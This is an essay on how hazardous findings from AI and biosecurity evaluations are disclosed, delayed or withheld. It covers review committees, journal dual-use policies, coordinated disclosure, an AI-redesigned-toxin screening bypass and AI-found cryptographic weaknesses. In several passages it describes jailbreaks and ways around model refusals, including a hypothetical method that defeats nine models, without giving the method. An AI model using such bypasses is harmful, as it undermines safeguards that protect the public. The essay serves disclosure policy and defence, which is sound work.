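| When will the committee reconsider? | On June 1, 2027, or earlier if someone publishes the same method. |

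The third question made the biggest difference. The group first wanted to withhold 60 transcripts but ended up removing a few numbers from 12 of them. Readers can still see where the model refused, where it reasoned badly and how the testers prompted it.

The public log might read, "We removed oven temperatures and times from 12 transcripts because they would help beginners rescue loaves. We will review this decision on June 1, 2027." All three members sign it. If a reader finds the same method in a 1974 cookbook, they have a good case for an appeal, because they can see from the log what the committee was worried about.

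An equally specific log could be dangerous in virology, because a log that is more useful to honest critics can also be more useful to an attacker. It would point readers to the settings that matter most, which is an attention hazard. The committee could write "experimental conditions" instead, but then the reader with the cookbook might never realize they had grounds to object.

### Can a committee catch a careless author?

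Navaie's committee meets only when someone wants to restrict something. Researchers who see no hazard in their work can publish all of it without consulting the committee, even if they are badly wrong. The procedure therefore limits unnecessary secrecy but does little to prevent careless publication.

The Meselson Center at RAND, a research organization, studies biological threats and published the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). Under this framework, the lead researcher on every biosecurity project completes a form about possible hazards before submitting the proposal. A second form follows within eight weeks of the project's start, and the team completes both again at the end. Managers and an independent review body use ratings of probability and impact to help decide whether the project should go ahead and what it can publish.

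If the lead researcher answers "no" to the first form's opening question about hazards, they can skip the rest of the form. This saves time but relies on the person who may be least likely to see a problem. But managers review the form, and repeating it at the end gives them another chance to catch a hazard. RAND's researchers tried the questions on real projects and in a tabletop exercise. An evaluator could combine RAND's early check with Navaie's public log, because they guard against opposite mistakes.

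Navaie's proposed committee can also lack independence. The lead researcher is a member, and the safety reviewer can work for the same organization. A company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the subject involves proprietary knowledge, so all the members could be its employees. But Navaie requires a named outsider when researchers claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. If the claim will be used to justify releasing a model, the committee must be a formal body with standing members and minutes, like the boards that approve medical research. Navaie doesn't say who chooses the outsiders.

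There is also no rule for disagreements. The committee has to sign the form, so one member might block a restriction by refusing. This would bring back the unilateralist's curse, because the member least worried about publication would decide. If each of three members has a 10% chance of missing a real hazard, a single refusal would block a needed restriction 27% of the time, compared with about 3% under a majority vote.

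Reviewing a report for hazards is a greater burden for small studies than for large ones. If three people each spend four hours on each of ten restrictions, the review takes 120 hours. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, so a review of this size would hardly have affected the budget. For two graduate students with a small benchmark, it could add weeks of work. Navaie acknowledges that poorer groups would need financial help.

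Navaie tried out the wider code by scoring eight influential papers against it, and a second person independently scored three of them. They gave the same score 83% of the time, which suggests that people can apply the scoring system fairly consistently. The exercise did not test the committee, the log or the appeal. Navaie describes the code as a proposal rather than a validated intervention, and wants a conference, funder or laboratory to try it on one group of projects and compare the results with those of another group.

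Navaie reports no organization that has adopted it. He expects companies to be reluctant to go first because they would take on a burden that their rivals would not. He suggests that conferences, funders or regulators should require it.

Nonprofits have less reason to delay meeting Navaie's standard, since most of them aren't racing to release a model and already do some of what it requires. In 2023 ARC Evals published its reasons for leaving details out, a way to request access and the conditions under which it might release more. To meet the standard, it would mainly have needed to complete the list of what it removed, name its reviewers and set a date for reconsidering the omissions.

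## What do journals, preprint servers and conferences require?

Unlike Navaie's committee, a journal editor sees every submitted paper, including those whose authors noticed no hazard. Biology journals have checked submissions for dual-use research for more than two decades. Such research is done for good ends, but someone could also use its results to cause harm.

### From the author's declaration to the editor's decision

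The check usually starts with the authors. In its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, expects researchers to be aware of dual-use concerns in their work and to take steps against misuse. In countries that regulate such research, authors should disclose whether the rules cover their study. If so, the paper should name the approving authority and give the approval's reference number. *Science* and *PNAS* were asking authors to identify possible dual-use work by about 2011, according to *Science Editor*, a magazine for journal editors.

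A declaration doesn't help if the authors miss the problem, so the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has added other checks. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure at its 16 journals. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of pathogens and toxins on a federal list. The journals also review manuscripts by hand, using questions about dual-use potential. As early as 2011, referees could alert the editor by ticking a box on the review form. ASM's checklist for editors (2022) links to a separate form for biosafety and biosecurity concerns.

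If any of these checks flags a manuscript, the editor-in-chief reads it. It may then go to a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government.

The checks overlap because they miss different things. A keyword search will find a named pathogen but may overlook a hazardous method described in general terms. It would work especially badly on AI evaluations, because it could flag a harmless table of scores that contains the name of a listed virus and miss a prompt that gets past a model's refusals without using any suspicious words.

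Springer Nature relies more on outsiders. Its editors can consult experts and send a manuscript for an extra round of peer review that covers only the dual-use risk. They publish if the benefits outweigh the risks, and they expect the risks to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely". They can also retract or remove a paper later, although that does little about copies already downloaded.

Editors have several options between printing everything and printing nothing.

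| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Publish with an editorial about the risks and benefits | ASM journals have done this with some flagged papers |
| Publish after the authors revise the text | Two bird flu papers in 2012 |
| Publish, but restrict some of the data | The botulinum toxin report of 2013, without the genetic sequence; a 2025 paper in *Science* on screening for AI-designed proteins, with some data available only to vetted applicants |
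| Refuse | Two papers at a journal whose editor described them at a meeting in 2008 |

### The editors' statement of 2003

Journals took on this responsibility after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, when politicians and scientists began to ask whether research papers might help terrorists. At ASM's urging, the US National Academy of Sciences held an open workshop in Washington on January 9, 2003. A group of editors, scientists and officials met separately the next day and drafted the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Its 32 signatories included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*.

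They agreed that when an editor concludes that publishing a paper would do more harm than good, "the paper should be modified, or not be published". Nearly all thought that some information was too dangerous to print, but they admitted that they couldn't capture it with lists or definitions, so each editor would have to recognize it case by case. The experts who screened the WMDP questions two decades later similarly relied on their own risk models.

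The same editors also promised to publish papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. An editor can't always keep both promises, because the details a laboratory needs to repeat an experiment may also help an attacker. Their statement includes no advice on which promise should take priority. AI evaluators face the same conflict over elicitation methods.

### The bird flu dispute

Two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals tested the 2003 promises in 2011. A Dutch team submitted one to *Science*, and a team led from the University of Wisconsin submitted the other to *Nature*. The US government asked the NSABB for advice, and that December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Only people with a certifiable need to know would receive the full papers.

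Nobody could put this plan into practice. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014), the main obstacle was who would decide which people qualified for access. One laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international, so no authority was both able and willing to control access.

There was also a legal problem, because a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, bars restrictions on reporting unclassified federally funded research except where statutes provide for them, as the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) recounts. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) says this left only open publication or classification, unless export controls applied. Classification was hardly practical for experiments the teams had done in unclassified laboratories.

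Both teams revised their papers, and the board met again in March 2012. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing the Wisconsin paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the Dutch paper's data, methods and conclusions once it was revised further. The board said it had changed its advice because the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse. Its members had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance of wild viruses, and they thought international cooperation against influenza depended on sharing information freely. Both papers appeared within three months.

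The board was judging revised manuscripts with more information, and a third of its voting members still opposed publishing one of them, so the original advice was not necessarily a mistake. But the board had recommended restricted access before anyone had set up a way to provide it. An AI evaluator that puts a detail in the Frontier Model Forum's second tier, for trusted networks, therefore needs to know beforehand who belongs to the network and who can admit new members.

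According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), the controversy exposed flaws in how the federal government weighed the benefits of research against security. The government responded with a policy that required funding agencies to review their research portfolios regularly and find ways to reduce the risks. As a result, part of the review took place before researchers had written a paper.

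### How often do journals refuse a paper?

At the time of the dispute, few journals had a procedure for dual-use papers. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) reports a survey that Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences sent to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on such papers, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed one in the previous five years.

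Both figures are rough. Editors with a policy may have been more likely to reply, and 12 journals are only 3% of the original 400. The nine journals are probably an undercount, because some editors didn't recognize the subject. One had never heard the term "dual-use research" but had reviewed papers that turned out to be examples of it. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

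Policies now appear to be more common, at least at prominent journals. In 2025 Hurst and Bobier examined the editorial policies of top life-science and AI journals and found relevant policies at roughly half of the life-science journals but only 22% of the AI journals. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the older survey, which sampled journals of every kind.

Far more journals have biosecurity policies than have refused a paper on biosecurity grounds. Nightingale (2015), in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, cites a study in which none of 127 editors-in-chief had refused a paper on those grounds alone. Nightingale also recalls the editor at the 2008 meeting whose journal had rejected two. One of those papers later appeared elsewhere after its author refused to make the changes the editor wanted. Gordon and colleagues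 found that, as of February 2023, the ASM journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns.

*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) lists the famous cases of disputed research: the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, the experiments on H5N1 and H7N1 bird flu, and the synthesis of horsepox. In every case, journals published the papers after review.

A survey of 127 editors can easily miss something this rare. If one editor in a hundred had refused a paper, a random sample of that size would include no such editor about 28% of the time (0.99^127). Counting refusals also leaves out papers that were changed and then published. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have on several occasions persuaded authors to redact or modify details.

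Refusals may be so rare because few papers are dangerous enough to suppress, or because editors are reluctant to suppress anything. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* gives some support to the second explanation, since US policy left editors few options between full publication and classification. Editors usually asked for more detail about safety measures and published the whole paper, often with an editorial on its scientific value.

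Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) points out that the organizations calling for dual-use assessments had said little publicly about how anyone was carrying them out. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (2020) recommends that journals bring in experts from several disciplines and publish the reviewers' comments with the paper. The comments would show readers whether anyone had raised a security concern and how the authors answered it. The editor would have to check the comments for hazards too, because a reviewer who explains exactly why a paragraph is dangerous also shows malicious readers what is most useful in it.

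### Preprint servers and AI conferences

Authors can avoid the whole procedure by posting a preprint, a version of the paper that appears online before peer review. *Preprinting Microbiology* (2017) called for preprint servers to adopt screening similar to that of traditional microbiology journals. The biology server bioRxiv checks submissions for material that might endanger public health, which can include dual-use research. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that this screening favors speed over thorough risk assessment, and that bioRxiv has not meaningfully updated its dual-use policy since generative AI became widespread.

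Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how much sensitive material is posted on bioRxiv. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025, used a keyword filter to narrow them to 2,361, and then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read the titles and abstracts of the newest 1,000. The model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work altered which species a pathogen can infect. It flagged 232 papers whose average score was at least 3 on one or more criteria. If the other filtered papers were similar, the total would be about 550, or 1% of all the preprints.

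The figure is weak evidence of danger. No large group of human experts checked the scores, and an abstract rarely contains the steps that an attacker would need. The result also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the 1,000 papers an average score of 1.16, while another model gave the same papers an average of 0.19. If a server used such a tool to decide which papers to hold back, many of its decisions would be almost arbitrary. The tool might still be useful for choosing papers for a person to read.

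AI researchers mostly use a different server, arXiv, whose moderators mainly check that a submission is scholarly and in the right subject category. Sharma and colleagues scored 500 random arXiv papers as a control. The average score was almost zero, as expected, because their criteria were about pathogens and most arXiv papers are about physics, mathematics or computing. The criteria would not detect a method for getting past a model's safeguards or a transcript of a successful cyber attack.

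The main machine-learning conferences have ethics rules. In 2025 NeurIPS required authors to complete a checklist, and one question was whether the paper described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer "no" if they justified it. Reviewers could send a paper to separate ethics reviewers. ICML required a statement about the work's broader impact. ICLR had a code of ethics and encouraged authors to add an ethics statement.

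None of these rules was specifically about results showing that a model has a dangerous capability. The NeurIPS question on safeguards would clearly apply to a dataset like WMDP. It fits a transcript or an elicitation technique less well, since neither is quite a dataset or a model, so an author could honestly answer that the question didn't apply, whether or not they had been careful. The disclosure levels that Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to adopt wouldn't fully solve this problem, because an author who published too much would still meet the standard.

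Specialists in computational biology have begun to discuss rules for their own papers. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop about sharing biological models and results. Individual participants suggested assessing risks early, applying different levels of oversight, and using training and publication standards to build norms. Their suggestions do not bind any journal or preprint server.

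### US policy after the May 2025 order

The federal government could require more of authors, but its latest policy leaves decisions about publication largely to journals. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded research likely to make pathogens more dangerous. Fourteen months later, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the previous dual-use policy.

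The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work with a biological agent that has, or is substantially likely to have, one of seven listed outcomes and could do serious harm to society. Work that could have such an outcome can be funded only after an independent federal panel reviews it. If a project may have crossed into the banned category, researchers must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognize and report such research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

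The rules on publication are far less strict. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous research, and editors "could consider" giving those papers more stringent review than usual. Authors must describe their precautions, any limits their funder placed on information, and the status of their institution's review only if the journal advises them to identify such work in their cover letters. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal preparedness agency, adds that the policy is not intended to impede publishing.

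Journal review could still be more useful if publishers knew about risky work before researchers submitted a manuscript. Researchers whose work needs the panel's approval must write a plan for reducing its risks, and the plan's safeguards can include this early notice. An editor would then have time to find suitable reviewers and arrange controlled access to any sensitive data, which nobody had done for the bird flu papers.

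The policy was not yet fully working when it appeared. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main federal funder of medical research, kept flagged projects on hold until the agencies had issued guidance and set up the panel. The policy's deadlines were October 2026 for the panel and November 2026 for the guidance.

Most AI evaluations fall outside the ban, which does not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers use software to design new biological agents. The exception is work that involves a country, institution or person on a federal list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as an attempt to separate high-risk laboratory research from studies that involve only computers. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor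 developments involving both AI and biology.

A company can therefore test a model on thousands of virology questions without falling under the ban. A study in which novices handle pathogens in a laboratory could fall under it if the study received federal funding and risked one of the listed outcomes. The trial by Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus, so it would probably have been allowed.

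The policy lists an information hazard among the possible forms of serious harm to society, and it requires lead researchers to consider "informational" risks before applying for funding. But this duty applies to researchers and institutions that receive federal funds for life-science research. Institutions that do the kinds of research the policy covers without such funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures.

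### Can journal review work for AI evaluations?

Most evaluations of AI models appear in a company's own report or as a preprint, so no journal editor reads them first. Even when authors submit their work to a journal, the review may come too late. Suppose a university team posts a paper on arXiv on March 3, including a transcript in which a model explains how to fix a failed virus culture. The team sends the same paper to a journal a week later. On May 20 a security reviewer asks the team to remove four lines from the transcript. The team removes them from the journal version, but by then the full transcript has been public for 11 weeks.

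The journal could prevent this only by persuading authors to wait before posting, which is difficult in a field where a model may be out of date in six months. Rejecting the paper would be even less effective, because an AI company can post its report on its own website the same day, whereas the rejected paper that Nightingale mentions had to find another journal.

Journal editors know that they review research late in the process. At the 2008 meeting, they objected to being the only gatekeepers and asked for review to begin with the decision to fund a project. An AI evaluator can similarly review hazards at the design stage, when it can still choose a harmless virus or split a task into unrelated parts. Some nonprofit and academic evaluators already do this through their own advisers.

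Reviewers may also lack the right expertise. A committee of microbiologists can judge a protocol for growing a virus, but may not know whether a prompting technique is novel or would work on a model that anyone can download. The World Health Organization discussed similar problems with publishers and editors in September 2025. According to WHO's summary, *Governance of dual-use research*, participants called for more expertise in emerging fields and better management of sensitive data and code, and saw alternative routes to publication as a weakness in the system.

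The best argument for journal rules is that they influence even researchers whose papers are never refused. Nightingale considers the 2003 statement an important influence on the field, and thinks that international associations of editors have an "unappreciated powerful role" in setting common standards. A researcher who expects to fill in a declaration after a project has a reason to think about the answer before starting. Many of the people who evaluate AI models for companies were trained as academics and still publish in journals, so they may bring this habit to their company work.

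It is unclear how strong this effect is. The surveys count policies and refusals, so they can't show whether a policy changed how authors wrote their papers. Journals also can't easily spread a norm that most of them haven't put in writing, and the 22% figure suggests that most AI journals haven't.

The author's declaration would be the easiest part of the system to copy. It doesn't require a security committee or the power to refuse papers, and an AI conference could add it to an existing checklist. Anyone submitting a paper on dangerous capabilities would have to state who checked it for hazards before it was posted anywhere, and what was removed as a result. A company could include the same two statements in its model report.

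## When is publication delayed, and who sees the details meanwhile?

Some of the details that authors remove can safely appear later, once somebody has repaired the weakness they describe. Computer security has a routine for this, called coordinated disclosure, which has four steps:

1. The finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker of the product confirms the flaw and works on a fix while the finder keeps quiet.
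3. A deadline runs from the day of the report.
4. The finder publishes once the fix is out and users have had time to install it, or when the deadline passes without one.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a well-known version of the deadline in 2021. The software's maker has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. If the maker misses the deadline, the team generally publishes anyway. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after it reports a flaw, which product has it and when the 90 days will end.

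The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed exposes users for a while, but a maker that knew the flaw would stay secret might never fix it.

The Frontier Model Forum has a looser rule in its reporting tiers for biology tests. It lets evaluators share details of how to exploit a particular model more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a preset time, "e.g. 12 months", which is about four times as long as Project Zero allows. The rule doesn't require wider sharing, and "more widely" could mean a trusted network instead of the public. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum advises against publishing findings that point to an exploitable vulnerability until someone has fixed it, and sets no time limit. If a flaw is still open after 12 months, an evaluator could therefore cite the Forum's guidance either for sharing the details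 or for withholding them.

### A flaw patched in two weeks and published in two years

The best-documented case of coordinated disclosure in AI and biology began in October 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that an order for its DNA would get past safety screening, which DNA manufacturers use to avoid supplying someone who wants to make a weapon. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the researchers sent redesigned versions to four companies, and nearly all the versions passed.

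The researchers privately showed a draft paper to a few trusted contacts. Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought it to the workshop and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it.

Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. The team then tested the defences on a wider set of 72 proteins and improved them further. The table shows who learned about the problem and when.

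| Date | Who learned about the flaw | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A few DNA companies, makers of screening software and US officials | None |
| About July 2024 | The members of an industry consortium, along with the fix | 9 months |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint with limited detail | 14 months |
| October 2025 | The public, through a fuller paper in *Science*; vetted applicants could request the rest | 24 months |

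In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz explains that the team followed the practice for "zero-day" flaws, which defenders don't yet know about, and waited to publish until protective measures were in place and widely adopted. This is a good reason for most of the first nine months of delay. A strict 90-day deadline would have expired in January 2024, about six months before the consortium's members heard about the problem. The consortium had more than 40 members in 10 countries, and any member that had not installed the patch would have been an obvious target.

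*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work like the originals. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

Patching accounts for less than half of the two years. Wittmann said the team wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent "a year and a half to nearly two years" working out what to include and how to release it. The government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts who advised the team disagreed, with some wanting everything published so that people could build on the work and others wanting restraint. *Science* then rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce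 the study, as The Tech reports.

The solution was managed access, run by a nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants must sign an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before they can see the sensitive data. Refused applicants get a list of reasons and can reply.

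IBBIS's technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the authors decided what to restrict by asking what someone could do with each kind of data, and whether publishing it would change the risk, given what was already available. As a result, they included a lot of information in the *Science* paper that the preprint had left out. They sorted the remaining material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening caught, and the software.

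The bird flu papers of 2011 had no such arrangement. This time, Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The scheme has rules for declassifying material when the risk subsides and for handing it to another organization if IBBIS closes.

One weakness is that Alexanian and Horvitz both co-wrote the paper. A critic who wants to check the 97% figure needs data from IBBIS, a nonprofit whose technical lead helped produce the figure and which Microsoft paid to manage the data. The promise to explain refusals helps, but it would help more if IBBIS also published the number of applicants and refusals.

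Wittmann and Alexanian both hope the next team will be much faster. It should be, because much of the delay came from designing a procedure that others can now copy.

### Cryptography: some results published, others held back

In 2026 AI companies had to make similar decisions about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so nobody needed time to install a fix.

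On November 30 Anthropic published a more alarming result from its unreleased models. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that the new algorithm could theoretically solve some of the mathematical puzzles behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers, but not those that protect data today. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.

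The companies were also keeping some discoveries private. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, the new encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

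The two companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies did not name the affected systems, but they urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics. A bank can replace its old encryption without knowing exactly how it fails, so in this case defenders lose little from not seeing the methods.

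*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the Trump administration since the summer. They told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

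Public communication went badly at first. On December 2 the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies and the government didn't issue coordinated statements until three days later.

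Some confusion was inevitable, since people will speculate about any secret weakness in encryption. But the first warning could have included basic facts from the December 5 statement, such as that the post-quantum standards were unaffected. Anthropic's unrelated papers had come out only two days before the NSA's warning, which made it easy to confuse the two.

### Should the research itself stop?

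The government reportedly wanted more than a delay in publication. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report of December 3 that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. The joint statement doesn't mention such a request.

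One reason for the request was that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A pause would reduce that risk because there would be fewer discoveries to steal.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, opposes slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite her for the point that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she doesn't think the recent findings show that current encryption has failed, but thinks they increase the need for adaptable defences.

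The companies' experience supports her. Two laboratories separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same. The evidence is weaker because they did not disclose whether they found the same weaknesses.

Goldwasser's argument doesn't fully resolve the concern about theft, since an adversary who can't yet make a discovery might be able to steal it. But restricting access to the results also reduces that risk, and it hinders defenders less than a pause would. Without the research, the NSA would have had less reason to issue its warning. The companies have an interest in agreeing with Goldwasser because a pause would restrict their work, but she could still be right.

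The NSA is also an unusual recipient for this kind of report. Coordinated disclosure rests on the assumption that the recipient wants the flaw fixed. The NSA helps to protect American systems, but it also breaks foreign codes, which an unpublished weakness could help it do. So far it has publicly urged everyone to upgrade, which suggests that it put defence first, but outsiders can't check what else it does with the details.

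The NSA may also see more than these findings. VandeHei reports that it scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, officials are reading test results that never appear in a model report because the model is never released to the public.

### What AI companies share with each other

AI companies also have a channel for telling one another about dangers before the public hears of them. All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

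- vulnerabilities in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorized access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks

Recipients can use the information only for safety and security. For example, they can use a rival's report to improve their own tests or safeguards, but not to make a more capable product. It would be hard to tell if someone broke this rule, because a technique that draws out a model's full ability in a safety test may also help make a better product.

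The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but gives no examples that an outsider could check.

In the brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and information goes in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body after an event that meets a set definition, and it is usually a legal duty. The table compares both with the two cases above.

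| Channel | What recipients learn | What triggers it | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | A member decides to share | Developers outside the Forum, governments, independent evaluators and the public |
| Incident report | What went wrong | An event meets the definition | Other developers and the public, unless the government tells them |
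| Private reports on cryptography | The weaknesses that the companies found | The companies found them and chose to report them | Most organizations that use the affected encryption |
| IBBIS scheme | Sensitive data and software from the protein study | The committee approves an application | People who can't show a legitimate reason for access |

A worrying test result, such as a model's high score on dangerous virology questions, will usually fall under the first channel because no incident has occurred. The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses and other early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels. It also advises governments not to let voluntary sharing trigger reporting duties, since companies would then share less.

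The Forum is probably right about the incentive, but its advice would let companies decide whether to tell a regulator about their most alarming results. The EU's code of practice is stricter, because its signatories must give the AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models.

The companies outside the agreement include xAI and the Chinese developers of the best models that anyone can download. Those models are the hardest to fix, so their developers would benefit most from a warning before release. But a company might reasonably hesitate to send details of a dangerous capability to a foreign competitor. Independent evaluators are also outside the agreement, even though they find some of the vulnerabilities. They can report a flaw to the affected developer, but they can't see whether another company has already found it. Government institutes have their own network for exchanging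 findings.

The agreement's full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a member that withholds information would face any consequences. The Forum also hasn't announced a deadline for members to publish what they share. Sharing a jailbreak with six companies may be safer than publishing it, but readers who rely on published reports learn nothing from the exchange.

### When there is no fix, or nobody to make it

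Coordinated disclosure works best when one company can repair the flaw and send everyone an update. The protein case came close to this, because only a few organizations made the screening software. Many hazardous findings can't be repaired this way. If a model gives a correct protocol for growing a dangerous virus, the developer can block the answer, but no patch will make the protocol harmless. A publication deadline serves no purpose in such cases, because publishing would not push anyone to fix the problem.

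A fix exists for the cryptographic weaknesses, but thousands of organizations have to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving the migration of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027. If they first reported the weaknesses in July 2026, a 12-month limit would expire in July 2027, just after these two companies, among the best-equipped in the world, expected to finish. Many hospitals and small banks would presumably still be using the old encryption. Even a complete migration wouldn't protect messages that an adversary had already recorded and could decrypt later.

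The Frontier Model Forum warns that information can fail to reach the people who need it if nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it or acting on it. It also points out that a system for receiving reports doesn't create the capacity to respond to them. For example, a government office might have an inbox for warnings about AI and biology but no biologist to read them.

These problems can combine. In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the refusals of nine models, and on March 1 it writes to all nine developers. Six of them, all members of the Forum, block the method by the end of the month. Two others never reply. The ninth developer lets anyone download its model, so it can't repair the copies that people already have.

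If the nonprofit waits for all nine fixes, it will never publish. If it follows a 90-day deadline, it will publish the phrasing on May 30. This would pressure the two silent companies but also give the method to everyone who has the ninth model. A 12-month limit would delay this until the following March.

The nonprofit could instead announce on May 30 that the method exists, that six developers have blocked it and that two have not replied, while keeping the phrasing private. Customers of the two companies could then ask why. Attackers would learn which models were worth trying, but they would still have to find the method themselves. Project Zero similarly announces flaws early without the technical details.

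A successful fix may not last. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies in the protein project, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the project's AI tools were already two years old. He wanted someone to repeat the study every six months. Before publishing the details of a patched flaw, an evaluator should therefore check that the patch still works against current models.

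### When does a delay become a permanent omission?

A delayed detail has a date or condition for release, and someone is responsible for checking whether it can be released yet. If it has neither a date nor a condition, the evaluator has permanently omitted it, even if they call it delayed. Permanent omission may be right for a pathogen protocol that will still be dangerous in 20 years. But the evaluator should say that the omission is permanent, because readers who expect to see the detail eventually may be less likely to ask for another way to check the claim.

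The protein case includes both kinds. Disclosure of the flaw's existence was only delayed, until the preprint came out. The restricted sequences and software are harder to categorize. IBBIS can declassify them when the risk subsides, but it has no set date for considering this, so the restriction could be permanent for the public. A scientist with a good reason can get access now.

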